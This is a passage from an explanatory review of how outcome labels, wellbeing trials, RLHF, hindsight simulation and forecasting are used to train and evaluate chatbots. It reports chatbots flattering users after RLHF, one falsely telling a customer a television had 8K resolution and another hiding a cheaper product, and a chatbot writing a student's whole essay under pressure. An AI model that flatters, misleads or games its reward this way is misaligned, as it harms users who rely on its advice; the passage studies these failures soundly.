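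The claim is weakest for decisions whose harm is visible only across many cases. An annotator who read that a hospital offers extra care to the patients it expects to be most expensive would have little reason to object, because the bias Obermeyer and colleagues found shows up only in the records of thousands of patients.

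## Wellbeing ratings: scoring how videos and chatbots affect people

Annotators who label moral scenarios have to imagine how an action would affect someone. Researchers can instead ask the people affected how they are doing and record their answers as the outcome. To do this, researchers first have to decide which kind of wellbeing to ask about.

Momentary feeling is how good or bad someone feels at a given moment. Researchers measure it by asking people to rate their mood right after an experience, or by sending them short surveys over several days, a method called experience sampling. Life satisfaction is how someone judges their life as a whole, and researchers often measure it with a single survey question on a scale from 0 to 10. Objective conditions, such as income, housing, health and how many friends someone sees, do not depend on how the person feels about them. Researchers get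 these from official records or by asking people for counts.

The three can change independently. Someone who moves abroad for a better job may be more satisfied with life but lonelier most evenings. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial with 625 American ChatGPT users. People who gave up AI assistants for two weeks became less lonely and saw more people in person than a comparison group did, but their emotional state and broader psychological wellbeing did not change significantly. A dataset that recorded only their mood would not clearly show that the break had helped them.

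### Adaptation and the use of rating scales

People adapt to their circumstances, so a rating depends on when researchers ask for it. Suppose a man rates his life 7 out of 10 before losing his sight, 4 a month afterward, and 6 after two years. The one-month rating makes blindness look three times as harmful as the two-year rating does. His rating may have recovered because he rebuilt a good life or because he came to expect less. If people in bad housing mostly lower their expectations, a system trained on their ratings would learn that those who have lived there longest need help least. Recording the condition of the housing as well would at least show that it was still bad.

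People also get used to chatbots. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the model's internal activations to make some versions warm and personal and others cold and formal. After the first conversation, participants rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap was 4 points, so ratings from the first day alone would have overestimated the lasting appeal of warmth nearly threefold.

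The other problem is that people use scales differently. If w is how well person i really is at time t, a simple model of the rating is

r = aᵢ + bᵢ × w

where aᵢ is how generously the person rates in general and bᵢ is how far they spread their answers. Suppose Ana and Ben both improve from w = 4 to w = 6. Ana has a = 5 and b = 0.5, so her rating rises from 7 to 8. Ben has a = 0 and b = 1.5, so his rises from 6 to 9. Ana looks better off than Ben at the start, although they are equally well. Subtracting each person's first rating removes a, but Ben still seems to have gained three times as much.

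Random assignment deals with most of this in a trial, because large groups will contain about the same mix of generous and severe raters. It fails if the treatment changes how people use the scale. For example, a chatbot that always sympathises might lead its users to judge their friends more strictly, and they would then rate them lower even if the friends behaved as before.

### Which of two videos is more pleasant

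Asking people to compare two things avoids both a and b. If Ana and Ben feel the same about two videos, they will put them in the same order however they use numbers. *How Would The Viewer Feel?* (Mazeika, Tang and colleagues, 2022) used such comparisons in an early attempt to collect wellbeing data on a large scale. The data was meant to offer an alternative to watch time, which video sites use as a proxy for what is good for viewers, much as hospitals used spending as a proxy for medical need.

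Two datasets use short, silent clips from Reddit and Instagram, about 14 seconds long on average. For the first, paid workers watched 61,046 clips and marked which of 27 emotions each one made them feel, and how strongly. About 13 people rated each clip. The best model's top guess was among the three strongest emotions for 68.9% of test clips, compared with 35.7% for always guessing amusement.

The second dataset covers 26,670 of these clips and ranks them by pleasantness. Workers saw two clips and were told to choose the one they thought *other workers* would find more pleasant, or to go by their own view if unsure. The labels are therefore mostly guesses about other people's feelings, though the workers had watched the clips themselves.

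Nine workers judged each pair, and the researchers kept it only if at least eight agreed. A pair that divided people evenly would pass only about 4% of the time, so this filter is much stricter than the four-out-of-five rule in ETHICS. It also discards most pairs on which viewers' feelings differ.

The model learns from the comparisons to give each clip a score. It converts the difference between two scores into the probability that one clip is more pleasant than the other, using the same formula that the sepsis reward model applied to pairs of hospital stays. If one clip scores 2 and another 0.5, the formula gives the first an 82% chance of being more pleasant. If the workers chose the other clip, training moves the two scores closer together or reverses their order.

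Only differences between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score would change nothing. The scores can therefore rank clips, but without a zero point they can't show whether watching a clip is better than putting the phone down. The size of the gap between two clips' scores is also hard to interpret. Because nearly all the workers agreed on every pair, training widens the gap even when one clip is only slightly more pleasant than the other, as long as the difference is obvious.

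The best model ordered 86.7% of test pairs correctly, where guessing would get 50%. A model that had not first learned to recognise human actions got only 63.4%. For lists of three or four clips, the best model got the whole order right 44.6% of the time. These results are for pairs on which people almost all agree, so they are weak evidence of how the models would do on harder comparisons.

Mazeika and colleagues discourage using the data in products because the 400 annotators, mostly American, do not represent viewers in general. The labels also cover only momentary feelings, so they don't show whether someone who enjoyed each of 200 clips later regretted spending the evening on them.

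Later work studies chatbots, where a transcript shows what users wrote as well as what they saw. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations to look for emotional cues. A small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of these cues, so an average over all users could easily miss the people a chatbot affects most.

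### ImpactBench: 809 tests of how chatbots behave

The largest recent collection of labels in this area is ImpactBench, which Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues (2026) describe in *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*. Its 809 metrics, drawn from 26 benchmarks, each describe something a chatbot might do in a conversation. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviours, such as encouraging users to reflect on their own reasoning, and 349 describe undesirable ones, such as using pet names.

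A language model wrote three scenarios for each metric and adapted each one for a teenager and an adult, for a total of 4,854. Another model played the user in conversations of up to six turns with each of ten chatbots, giving 48,540 conversations. The simulated user tried to make the chatbot fail, for example by demanding a direct answer. A judge model read each conversation and decided whether the metric's behaviour had occurred. A chatbot passes if it shows a desirable behaviour or avoids an undesirable one.

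| Area | Desirable behaviour shown | Undesirable behaviour avoided |
|---|---|---|
| All metrics | 68.7% | 53.1% |
| Privacy and security | 80.6% | 72.8% |
| Physical health | 72.9% | 34.9% |
| Social relationships | 67.0% | 53.9% |
| Learning and skills | 45.9% | 16.3% |

In one of the learning scenarios, a student with a deadline asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis statement and an outline. It first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay.

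The judge matched the majority verdict of human experts in 83.3% of reviewed cases. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reported kappa of 0.667 implies a chance agreement of 50%, since (0.833 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.667. The judge's score was therefore two thirds of the way from chance to perfect agreement.

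That result appears to rest on only 36 conversations. The 19 outside experts reviewed 18 metrics, but a majority verdict requires several reviewers for the same conversation, and only four metrics had that. Each metric had nine conversations, for a total of 36, and 30 out of 36 is 83.3%. A sample of that size is compatible with a true rate from about 68% to 92%. The experts also often disagreed with one another on these four metrics. Two reviewers gave the same verdict between 44% and 73% of the time, depending on the metric.

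There are other reasons to be cautious about the scores. GPT-5.6 Luna judged every conversation, including its own, and Claude Sonnet 5 played the user even when it was the chatbot under test. These two models ranked second and third on desirable behaviour. On seven metrics about intruding on users' plans, no chatbot passed in any conversation, and Archiwaranguprok and colleagues want to check the scoring rules before attributing this result to the models.

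Better scoring would not remove the main limitation, that no person's wellbeing changed in any of the 48,540 conversations. The labels record behaviour that is assumed to be good or bad for people, based on expert judgement and earlier benchmarks. The benchmark's website, MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, describes it as "measuring AI's impact on human well-being". The paper more carefully calls the metrics "behavioral proxies" and notes that a chatbot can pass a test of supporting users' independence without making anyone more independent. It also warns that failure rates under deliberate pressure do not show how often chatbots fail in ordinary use.

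### Trials that measured users after weeks

To find out whether such behaviour affects people, researchers have to vary it and follow the users. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that did this, run by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice, and to personal, impersonal or freely chosen topics, making nine groups. Standard questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and compulsive use.

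Loneliness and contact with other people both fell slightly over the four weeks. Because every group used a chatbot, the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change, and Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes. People who talked to the chatbot for longer each day ended up lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable. But they chose how long to talk, and someone who is becoming lonelier may well use a chatbot more.

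The comparison between text and voice has a stronger design. For the same amount of daily use, both voice groups ended slightly less lonely than the text group, by 0.03 to 0.04 points on a scale from 1 to 4. The comparison is still not purely random, because voice users chose to talk for longer and the analysis adjusts for that difference.

The result shows that benchmarks that count kind messages can rank two chatbots differently from measures of their users' loneliness. According to automated classifiers, 47% of the text chatbot's messages were empathetic, compared with 29% of the neutral voice's, and the text chatbot also reminded users more often of the value of human relationships. A judge model would probably have scored the text chatbot higher, yet its users ended up slightly lonelier. Text and voice differed in many other ways, so the result does not show that empathy did harm.

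The results include only 981 of the 2,539 people who enrolled. The researchers excluded anyone who skipped three days in a row, sent too few messages or returned surveys late. If some people stopped because the conversations upset them, the treatment itself caused their outcomes to be missing.

Kirk and colleagues lost far fewer people, with 89% of the daily users completing the study. They also ran a trial with 1,506 people who talked to the chatbot only once. Four weeks of daily conversations brought no discernible benefit to psychological or social health. People who talked to the warm versions grew more attached but enjoyed the chatbot less over time, and when conversations ended they rated their sadness 6 points higher out of 100 than people who talked to the cold versions.

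*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that assigned 1,364 Americans to a chatbot that agreed with them, a neutral one, one that challenged them, or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it every other day for three weeks. Users of the chatbot that agreed with them felt better after each conversation than users of the neutral one, but they rated their satisfaction with real social contact slightly lower, at 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7. They spent as much time with other people as before. The ratings don't show whether their social lives became less rewarding or whether using the chatbot led them to judge their social lives by a higher standard.

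Zhao and colleagues tested the overall effect of AI use by using a browser extension to block 36 AI services, for two weeks in one group and one day in the other. The longer break reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations, and two weeks after it ended the difference between the groups was 0.16. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and some said they asked family or colleagues for help instead during the break.

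This finding is plausible, but uneven dropout could explain it. In the two-week group 14% dropped out, compared with 26% in the one-day group, perhaps because full compliance earned participants $80 in the two-week group and less than $6 in the one-day group. The effect would disappear if loneliness had fallen by about 0.4 standard deviations more among people who left the one-day group than among those who stayed, with no such difference in the two-week group. An analysis that gave more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out produced similar results, but it can correct only for differences that the researchers recorded. Participants also knew which group they were in and may have expected a break to be good for them.

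Chatbots can also help. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) tested a wellbeing app for American students in a six-week randomised trial. By the end, users reported more positive feelings than the control group, by 0.33 standard deviations. Loneliness fell in both groups but faster among the app's users. The researchers suspect this was partly because the app encouraged students to do things with other people, such as expressing gratitude.

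None of these trials lasted longer than six weeks. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of the companion service Character.AI for about a year and found that those who used it for companionship tended to have lower wellbeing later. But it was a survey without random assignment, and only 439 of the 1,182 people who answered the first questionnaire answered the second. The researchers' statistical correction for this dropout depends on assumptions about why people left.

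### Which of these could train a system

Momentary ratings are the easiest labels to train on because people give them immediately, about a particular video or conversation. But they can push a system in the wrong direction. In a separate experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, 500 people tried all three styles of chatbot, and 54.6% chose to continue with the flattering one. Training on those choices would make a chatbot more flattering, while training on people's satisfaction with their friends and family three weeks later would make it less flattering.

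A judge model's scores are just as convenient, since it can score any transcript within seconds. They can also reflect things users overlook in the moment, such as whether a student learned anything. But a chatbot trained to maximise these scores would learn to do whatever the judge scores highly, including what it scores highly by mistake. Nobody has measured how most of the 809 behaviours affect people.

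Trial outcomes are the only labels here that measure an effect on users, but there are far too few of them to train on directly. Fang and colleagues collected more than 300,000 messages, or about 300 per person, and each person has only one overall change in loneliness. As with sepsis patients, the outcome does not reveal which of the many steps mattered. The effects are also small. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations between two chatbots, a simple trial needs

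n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,570

people in each group at the end. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start can cut that number by more than half, but a developer still could not repeat such a trial for every change to a model.

The best use of trials is probably to find out which behaviours are worth scoring. Kirk and colleagues have already linked ratings to a trial in part. They had a language model rate 100 chatbots on how much each tried to form a relationship with the user, and placed these ratings on the same scale as the versions in their trial. The typical chatbot released in 2025 fell a little over a quarter of the way from the unmodified model to the warmest version. A developer could use such a rating as a label and set its weight according to the effects on the trial's participants. This assumes that warmth has the same effect in other chatbots as in the one they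 tested, and every other behaviour would need its own trial.

Someone would still have to choose which outcome to measure. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *SRI research leads ask whether AI can support human flourishing* describes a 2026 position paper that proposes an optional chatbot mode, designed and evaluated for longer-term results such as steady progress and less regret. Letting users opt in avoids imposing one idea of a good life on everyone. But measuring regret also relies on people's own ratings, and those who have adapted to a poor choice may report very little regret.

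## Chatbot advice: ratings given before and after the consequences are known

Developers already collect ratings from chatbot users on a large scale, but most users rate an answer as soon as they have read it. Someone who asks which laptop to buy can press thumbs-up long before finding out whether the laptop does what they need. Developers use these early ratings as labels in RLHF.

### How RLHF turns ratings into behaviour

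RLHF has three steps. People first compare pairs of answers and say which is better. Developers then fit a reward model, which gives each answer *a* to a message *x* a score r(x, a). It uses the same formula as the sepsis reward model, so a wider gap between two scores means that more people should prefer the higher-scoring answer. Finally, developers adjust the chatbot to produce answers with higher scores. If π(a | x) is the probability that the chatbot gives answer a, and π₀(a | x) is what that probability was before this step, training maximises the average of

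r(x, a) − β × log[π(a | x) / π₀(a | x)]

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the chatbot's earlier behaviour, and β sets its size.

This can turn a slight preference among raters into a strong tendency in the chatbot. Suppose a chatbot starts out giving flattering and candid answers equally often, and 55% of raters prefer the flattering ones. The formula gives a score gap of 0.2. With β = 0.1, the best policy under this objective has odds of e^(0.2/0.1), or 7.4 to 1, in favour of flattery, so the chatbot flatters people in 88% of its answers.

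### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company admitted that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. It began restoring the previous version on 28 April. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

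The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy (excessive agreement and flattery). None of its pre-launch evaluations measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but users in a small trial seemed to like the model, and OpenAI launched the update. Such trials also count thumbs-up ratings, so OpenAI relied partly on the same kind of label both to train the model and to approve it.

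OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the episode does not isolate the effect of the thumbs data. In its first post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily. The longer post lists other remedies, such as tests for sycophancy and a commitment to block launches over bad behaviour, but gives no method for measuring long-term satisfaction.

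The problem went beyond one update. HealthDay's *Want A Bootlicking Yes Man?* (2026) reports a study in *Science* in which chatbots tended to agree with people who asked for personal advice, even those who described harmful or illegal behaviour.

### A forecast that the chatbot can influence

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, argue that the timing of the rating creates a reason to mislead. Let U be how well things turn out for the user after the chat. At the end of the chat, the user doesn't know U and can only rate what they expect:

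immediate rating = E[U | what the user believes after the chat]

A chatbot can raise this number by giving advice that makes U higher, or by making the user too optimistic. Training rewards both equally. A hindsight rating, which the user gives after learning the consequences, depends much less on those beliefs:

hindsight rating = E[U | what the user has seen happen]

Collecting real hindsight ratings is slow, and it may harm people if a developer lets them act on bad advice just to get labels. Liang and colleagues therefore simulate the consequences, in a method they call reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation.

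They developed it mainly on a shopping task. Each case has three products from one of ten categories, and each product has a price and eight features. The chatbot has the full product list, while the customer has to ask. The customer needs a particular feature, such as 8K resolution in a television, and may want the cheapest product that has it. The method then works as follows:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot and chooses one of the products or none.
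2. A language model simulates what happens next, for example that the customer finds out whether the television has 8K resolution.
3. A rater who knows both the chat and the simulated outcome compares it with another chat and picks the better one.
4. The developers train the chatbot on these choices, just as in ordinary RLHF.

Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion parameters, played the customer, simulated the outcomes and gave the ratings for 11,000 comparisons. No people took part in the training. In a separate check with 30 people for each of ten cases, the model's preference matched the majority's in all ten. This is encouraging, but with so few cases the true agreement rate could be as low as about 70%.

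Liang and colleagues measured success by true utility. It is 0 if the customer buys nothing and −1 if the product lacks the required feature. Otherwise it is

lowest price of any suitable product / price the customer paid

In one case, two televisions had 8K resolution, one priced at $1,438 and the other at $1,860. Buying the first scores 1, and buying the second scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. A chatbot trained on immediate ratings recommended a third television, priced at $1,010, and told the customer that it had 8K resolution, although the product list did not give its resolution.

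The table shows average results in simulated tests of a small chatbot, Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters. Satisfaction ratings run from −1 to 1.

| Ratings used in training | Satisfaction | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| After outcomes simulated by the large model | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| After outcomes simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |

Training on immediate ratings produced nearly perfect satisfaction, but most purchases were unsuitable. The last row is more surprising because using the small model removed most of the harm, even though it simulates outcomes less accurately than the large one.

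### Why an inaccurate simulation can still help

Liang and colleagues explain that this happens because the simulator's mistakes do not depend on what the chatbot told the customer. If exaggerating cannot change the simulated outcome, the chatbot gains nothing from it. Developers can easily meet this condition when the simulator is a language model by leaving the chat out of its prompt.

An invented example shows the condition's effect. With candid advice, 80% of customers expect to end up with a suitable product, and 80% do. With exaggerated advice, 95% expect to, but only 40% do. The table gives the share of chats that would get a good rating.

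| When the customer rates the chat | Candid advice | Exaggerated advice |
|---|---|---|
| Straight after the chat | 80% | 95% |
| After an accurate simulation | 80% | 40% |
| After a simulation that is wrong 20% of the time, at random | 68% | 44% |
| After a simulation that believes the chatbot | 80% | 95% |

Random errors reduce the advantage of candid advice from 40 points to 24. The original problem returns in full if the simulator has the chat as input and treats the chatbot's claims as true.

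A simulator that is independent of the chat can still lead to bad advice. If it were wrong more than half the time, exaggeration would again get better ratings. Its errors can also favour particular products. A simulator that always predicts that cheap laptops last ten years would teach the chatbot to recommend them, even while describing them honestly. The rater also still reads the chat, so a charming chatbot may get higher ratings than its advice deserves.

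The simulation also has to run far enough into the future. Liang and colleagues show that if each step counts γ times as much as the one before, stopping after N steps leaves out at most a fraction γ^(N+1) of the largest possible difference between two outcomes. With γ = 0.9, that is 31% after ten steps and 1.3% after forty. This limit doesn't account for errors in the steps that are simulated.

Raters can also miss facts that the outcome doesn't reveal. In one failure that Liang and colleagues report, a customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. A chatbot trained with hindsight simulation recommended one for $950 and called it the only suitable option, although another cost $770. The buyer would learn that the racks adjust, but not that a cheaper model existed, so training on this kind of hindsight can still reward hiding prices. Liang and colleagues also tested a fuller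 version that shows the rater all the relevant information, which is seldom possible outside a simulation.

### A test with 200 people

Liang and colleagues then recruited 200 Americans to shop in ten of the test cases, half with a chatbot trained on immediate ratings and half with one trained on hindsight ratings, both versions of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. Participants could ask about prices and the feature they needed, and received answers the model had generated in advance. They chose a product or none and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone gave a second rating, and buyers decided whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used these decisions to measure regret.

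| Average | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Hindsight rating | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 0.64 | 0.23 |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have no reason to prefer either chatbot. But customers of the first chatbot would have been better off, on average, buying nothing, which scores 0. The gap of 1.06 points in hindsight ratings is more than five standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

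The shopping task, however, has a known right answer. Every product either has the feature on its list or doesn't, and the researchers could tell participants which during a study that took about five minutes. The participants were also shopping for a requirement somebody else had set. A person who asks whether to leave a job has no such list to check and may wait years for the result. Liang and colleagues accept that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold in many stages.

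Some evidence suggests that the training carries over to other tasks. After training only on shopping, the chatbot's average accuracy on a set of tests for made-up facts rose from 0.44 to 0.50, while training on immediate ratings lowered it to 0.43. Those tests have known answers too, so they show that the chatbot became more truthful but not that its advice on open-ended questions improved.

### Asking real users again

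*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes BITE, a Chrome extension that collects a second rating in everyday life. When someone chats with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel, shopping or homework, a pop-up asks them to rate the answer. BITE then checks the emails they open in Gmail. When one seems related to the chat, BITE shows them the chat again and asks whether it influenced their decision and whether they would now rate the answer differently.

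Eight people used BITE for two weeks. It captured 182 conversations, and 71 of them received a second rating, on average 44 hours after the first. The table shows how many ratings changed.

| Rating | Raised | Lowered |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 |

In 132 of the 161 changes, the participant's opinion of the answer got worse. One participant confidently repeated ChatGPT's account of a workplace policy to colleagues, then learned from one of them that the policy no longer applied. Other participants came to think better of the answer. One, who had asked a chatbot about a school project, raised their scores for relevance and accuracy after reading several papers.

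The statistical evidence is weak. Only the change in trust was significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be after correcting for testing five kinds of rating. All 29 changes in clarity went in the same direction, yet the p-value was 0.068. A test that treated the 29 ratings as independent could not have given a value that high, but a common form of the test gives this value for four people whose ratings all changed in one direction. The test therefore probably compared people rather than ratings, which is the right approach but leaves very little data.

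BITE also had no comparison group that gave a second rating without any related event. People often change their scores when they rate the same thing twice, as the PRISM annotators did. If most first ratings are 4 or 5 out of 5, even random changes will mostly lower them. One participant said that the repeated surveys had made them more critical of the chatbot's praise. BITE's results show that opinions change after a chat, but they can't separate the effect of consequences from the effect of being asked again.

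### What an email can and cannot show

BITE asks its second question when an email is on the same topic as the chat and more than half of the distinct words in the two texts combined appear in both.

This rule can trigger the question even when the user has not followed the chatbot's advice. A user who asked about hotels in Rome might get an email advertising one, or a booking confirmation for a hotel that a friend suggested. Gebreegziabher and colleagues say that an email does not prove that the user followed the advice or that the advice caused anything.

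The rule also misses many real consequences. A chat with 300 distinct words can never match an email with 100, because even if every word of the email appeared in the chat, the result would be only 0.33. The rule also misses actions that leave no email, and chats on a phone. Homework accounted for 69% of the captured interactions, and a student may well not have a grade two days later. Many of the 71 second ratings are therefore better described as reconsidered opinions than as ratings made with knowledge of the consequences.

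### Consent to linking chats with later behaviour

To learn what users did between the chat and the email, researchers need their browsing history, which can reveal far more than the chat. BITE records the sites visited, the times and the page titles on the user's computer. It asks for permission to upload from this record only when it asks for the second rating, and only for the period between that chat and that email. The user can see the period and can refuse without affecting later requests. If the user agrees, BITE uploads only the visits to sites relevant to the event.

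This is a better basis for consent than a single agreement at the start, because by then people know what they would be sharing and why. Most participants were comfortable with it, although three of the eight wanted to choose individual pages or sites. People must still place broad trust in the extension, since it has to read their chats and emails to select what to ask about, including emails from people who never agreed to take part.

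Event-by-event consent also creates a new kind of missing data, because people are likely to refuse most often when the matter is a divorce, a debt or an illness, where bad advice does the most harm. A system trained on the shared records would then learn mostly about homework and shopping. Developers could reduce the problem by asking only for a second rating and a short description of what happened, without the browsing history.

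### Larger follow-ups

The largest body of evidence on later regret comes from ordinary thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 rated interactions with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They looked for conversations that could lead people to adopt false beliefs or let the chatbot make moral judgements or personal decisions for them. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

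Some users came back to the same conversation after acting on it. Their ratings were well below average when they had, for example, sent a message Claude had drafted and then regretted it. But when they had come to believe something false, their ratings stayed above average. Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers identified the cases, since regret was often one of the signs of the first group and expressions of new conviction were a sign of the second. Even so, it shows that hindsight ratings can correct a label only if the person finds out that something went wrong. Someone who has cut off a relative over an imaginary conspiracy may still be grateful for the advice.

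*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the UK's AI Security Institute in which 2,302 British adults talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a randomly chosen control group talked about hobbies. When asked again two to three weeks later, about 75% of those who had discussed a problem said they had followed the chatbot's advice.

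People who had followed the chatbot's personal advice rated its effect on their feelings about 1 point higher, on a 5-point scale, than those who had not. This gap does not prove that the advice worked, because it was nearly the same in the control group, which received suggestions about hobbies (0.98 points, against 1.00 for personal advice). People who act on suggestions may be more motivated, or more inclined to report that things went well. The randomized comparison of the two groups found no lasting difference in wellbeing. A delayed rating records what someone thinks of an outcome, but it cannot show what the advice contributed without a comparison group.

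The delay still mattered because, straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. Labels collected on the day would have counted against any chatbot that got people to talk about their problems.

Repeated use of a chatbot can also change later ratings. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day trial of relationship advice with 992 people, in which opinions of the chatbot's competence and usefulness depended more on repeated use than on whether it had personal information about the user. A second rating may therefore reflect the conversations since the first rating as well as the results of the advice.

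Waiting longer to ask participants again would reveal more consequences, but fewer people would answer. About 95% of participants in the British trial answered again after two to three weeks, a far higher share than in the year-long Character.AI survey that *Living with AI Companions* describes.

### Errors that hindsight adds

Knowing the outcome can make a rater less fair, as it did when people judged a physician's decision to operate. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, found the same effect even in students who had all the relevant information the decision-maker had. People who know an outcome also overestimate how likely it had seemed beforehand. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) cites signs of the same tendency in language models. Replacing human raters with a model, as Liang and colleagues did, therefore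 does not necessarily avoid it.

Suppose a traveller asks a chatbot whether to buy a non-refundable ticket for $200 or a refundable one for $300, and 10% of such travellers later cancel. The non-refundable ticket always costs $200. The refundable one costs $300 if the traveller flies and nothing if they cancel, for an average of $270. For someone who can afford to lose $200, the non-refundable ticket is the better choice.

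If the chatbot recommends the nonrefundable ticket to 100 people, the 90 who travel might rate the advice 4 out of 5, and the 10 who cancel might rate it 1, for an average of 3.7. If it recommends the refundable ticket, the 90 who travel each spend an extra $100 for nothing. But few of them will think about that, so all 100 might rate the advice 4. Training on these ratings would teach the chatbot to recommend the refundable ticket, even though it is the worse bet.

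Collecting more ratings would not help, because the average is biased. People notice a loss from following advice more readily than a saving they missed, so hindsight ratings may push a chatbot towards excessive caution, much as immediate ratings push it towards flattery. Asking travellers how much they spent, instead of how satisfied they were, would solve the problem for plane tickets, but no such figure exists for a choice between two careers. A real person can report only on the future that happened, while a simulator could at least show the rater how both options might turn out across many possible futures.

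## Resolved news events and policy trials: outcome labels that need no annotator

Hindsight ratings still depend on how a person judges what happened, but other labels require only a fact that anyone can look up, such as who won an election or how many people in a trial of a job programme found work. Developers have started to train language models on forecasting questions that later news resolves. Labels from archives of randomised trials are harder to produce but more useful for a dataset of past decisions, because they measure the effect of a decision.

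### How Future-as-Label trains a forecaster

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *Future-as-Label*, trained an open language model, Qwen3-32B, on 5,120 yes-or-no questions about politics, business and other news. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers freeze a collection of news articles at a date t and write a question about something that should be settled after t, using only those articles.
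2. The model reads material dated up to t and makes four separate forecasts, each with its own reasoning.
3. A second language model, which never sees the forecasts, reads later articles and determines whether the event happened.
4. Each forecast p earns a reward of log(p) if the event happened and log(1 − p) if it did not.
5. Training makes the reasoning behind the better forecasts more likely and the reasoning behind the worse ones less likely.

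Suppose the four forecasts are 90%, 70%, 60% and 20%, and the event happens. The rewards are −0.11, −0.36, −0.51 and −1.61, which average −0.65. The first forecast is 0.54 above the average and the last is 0.96 below it, so training mostly discourages the reasoning that led to 20%. That reasoning may have been sound, and the event may just have been unlikely. Over thousands of questions, such luck averages out, and the model gets the highest reward by giving probabilities that match how often events happen.

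The second model is a kind of annotator, but it only identifies what happened, not whether it was good for anyone. It can still make mistakes, and the researchers dropped questions it could not answer with high confidence.

### Keeping the answer out of the records

All the events had already happened when training began, so the answers could have leaked into the model's forecasts. Leakage means that a model has information during training or testing that it would not have had at the time of the decision. To guard against it, Turtel and colleagues excluded articles with missing or ambiguous dates and used only events settled after the model's original training data ended, so the results could not be in that data. A date check would still miss articles that publishers updated without changing the date.

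Decision records can also contain information added after the outcome. If a court clerk enters a defendant's new address after a missed hearing, a model trained on the finished file can use the address to "predict" the missed hearing. The model will look accurate in tests but fail when a court uses it before a hearing, because the clerk has not yet made the change.

The researchers tested the model on later questions, 500 of their own and 293 written by people for the forecasting site Metaculus. Calibration error is the average gap, among forecasts of similar confidence, between the forecast probability and how often the events happened. Lower is better for both measures in the table.

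| Model | Brier score, Metaculus | Calibration error, Metaculus | Brier score, own questions | Calibration error, own questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | 0.247 | 0.218 | 0.243 | 0.173 |
| Same model, median of seven forecasts | 0.239 | 0.229 | 0.248 | 0.186 |
| Same model after training | 0.179 | 0.104 | 0.198 | 0.060 |
| Qwen3-235B, about seven times larger | 0.211 | 0.191 | 0.226 | 0.170 |

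Training improved the Brier score by 27% on the Metaculus questions and by 19% on the researchers' own, and it halved the calibration error on Metaculus. But the untrained model was a very weak baseline. Its Brier score was barely better than the 0.25 it would have gotten by always answering 50%, and its log score was worse than if it had done so.

Part of the gain could come from the model learning how often such questions end in "yes". If a quarter of the events happened, a constant forecast of 25% would score 0.188, not far from the trained model's 0.179 on Metaculus. Turtel and colleagues did not compare their model with a constant forecast.

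### Forecasting tomorrow's news

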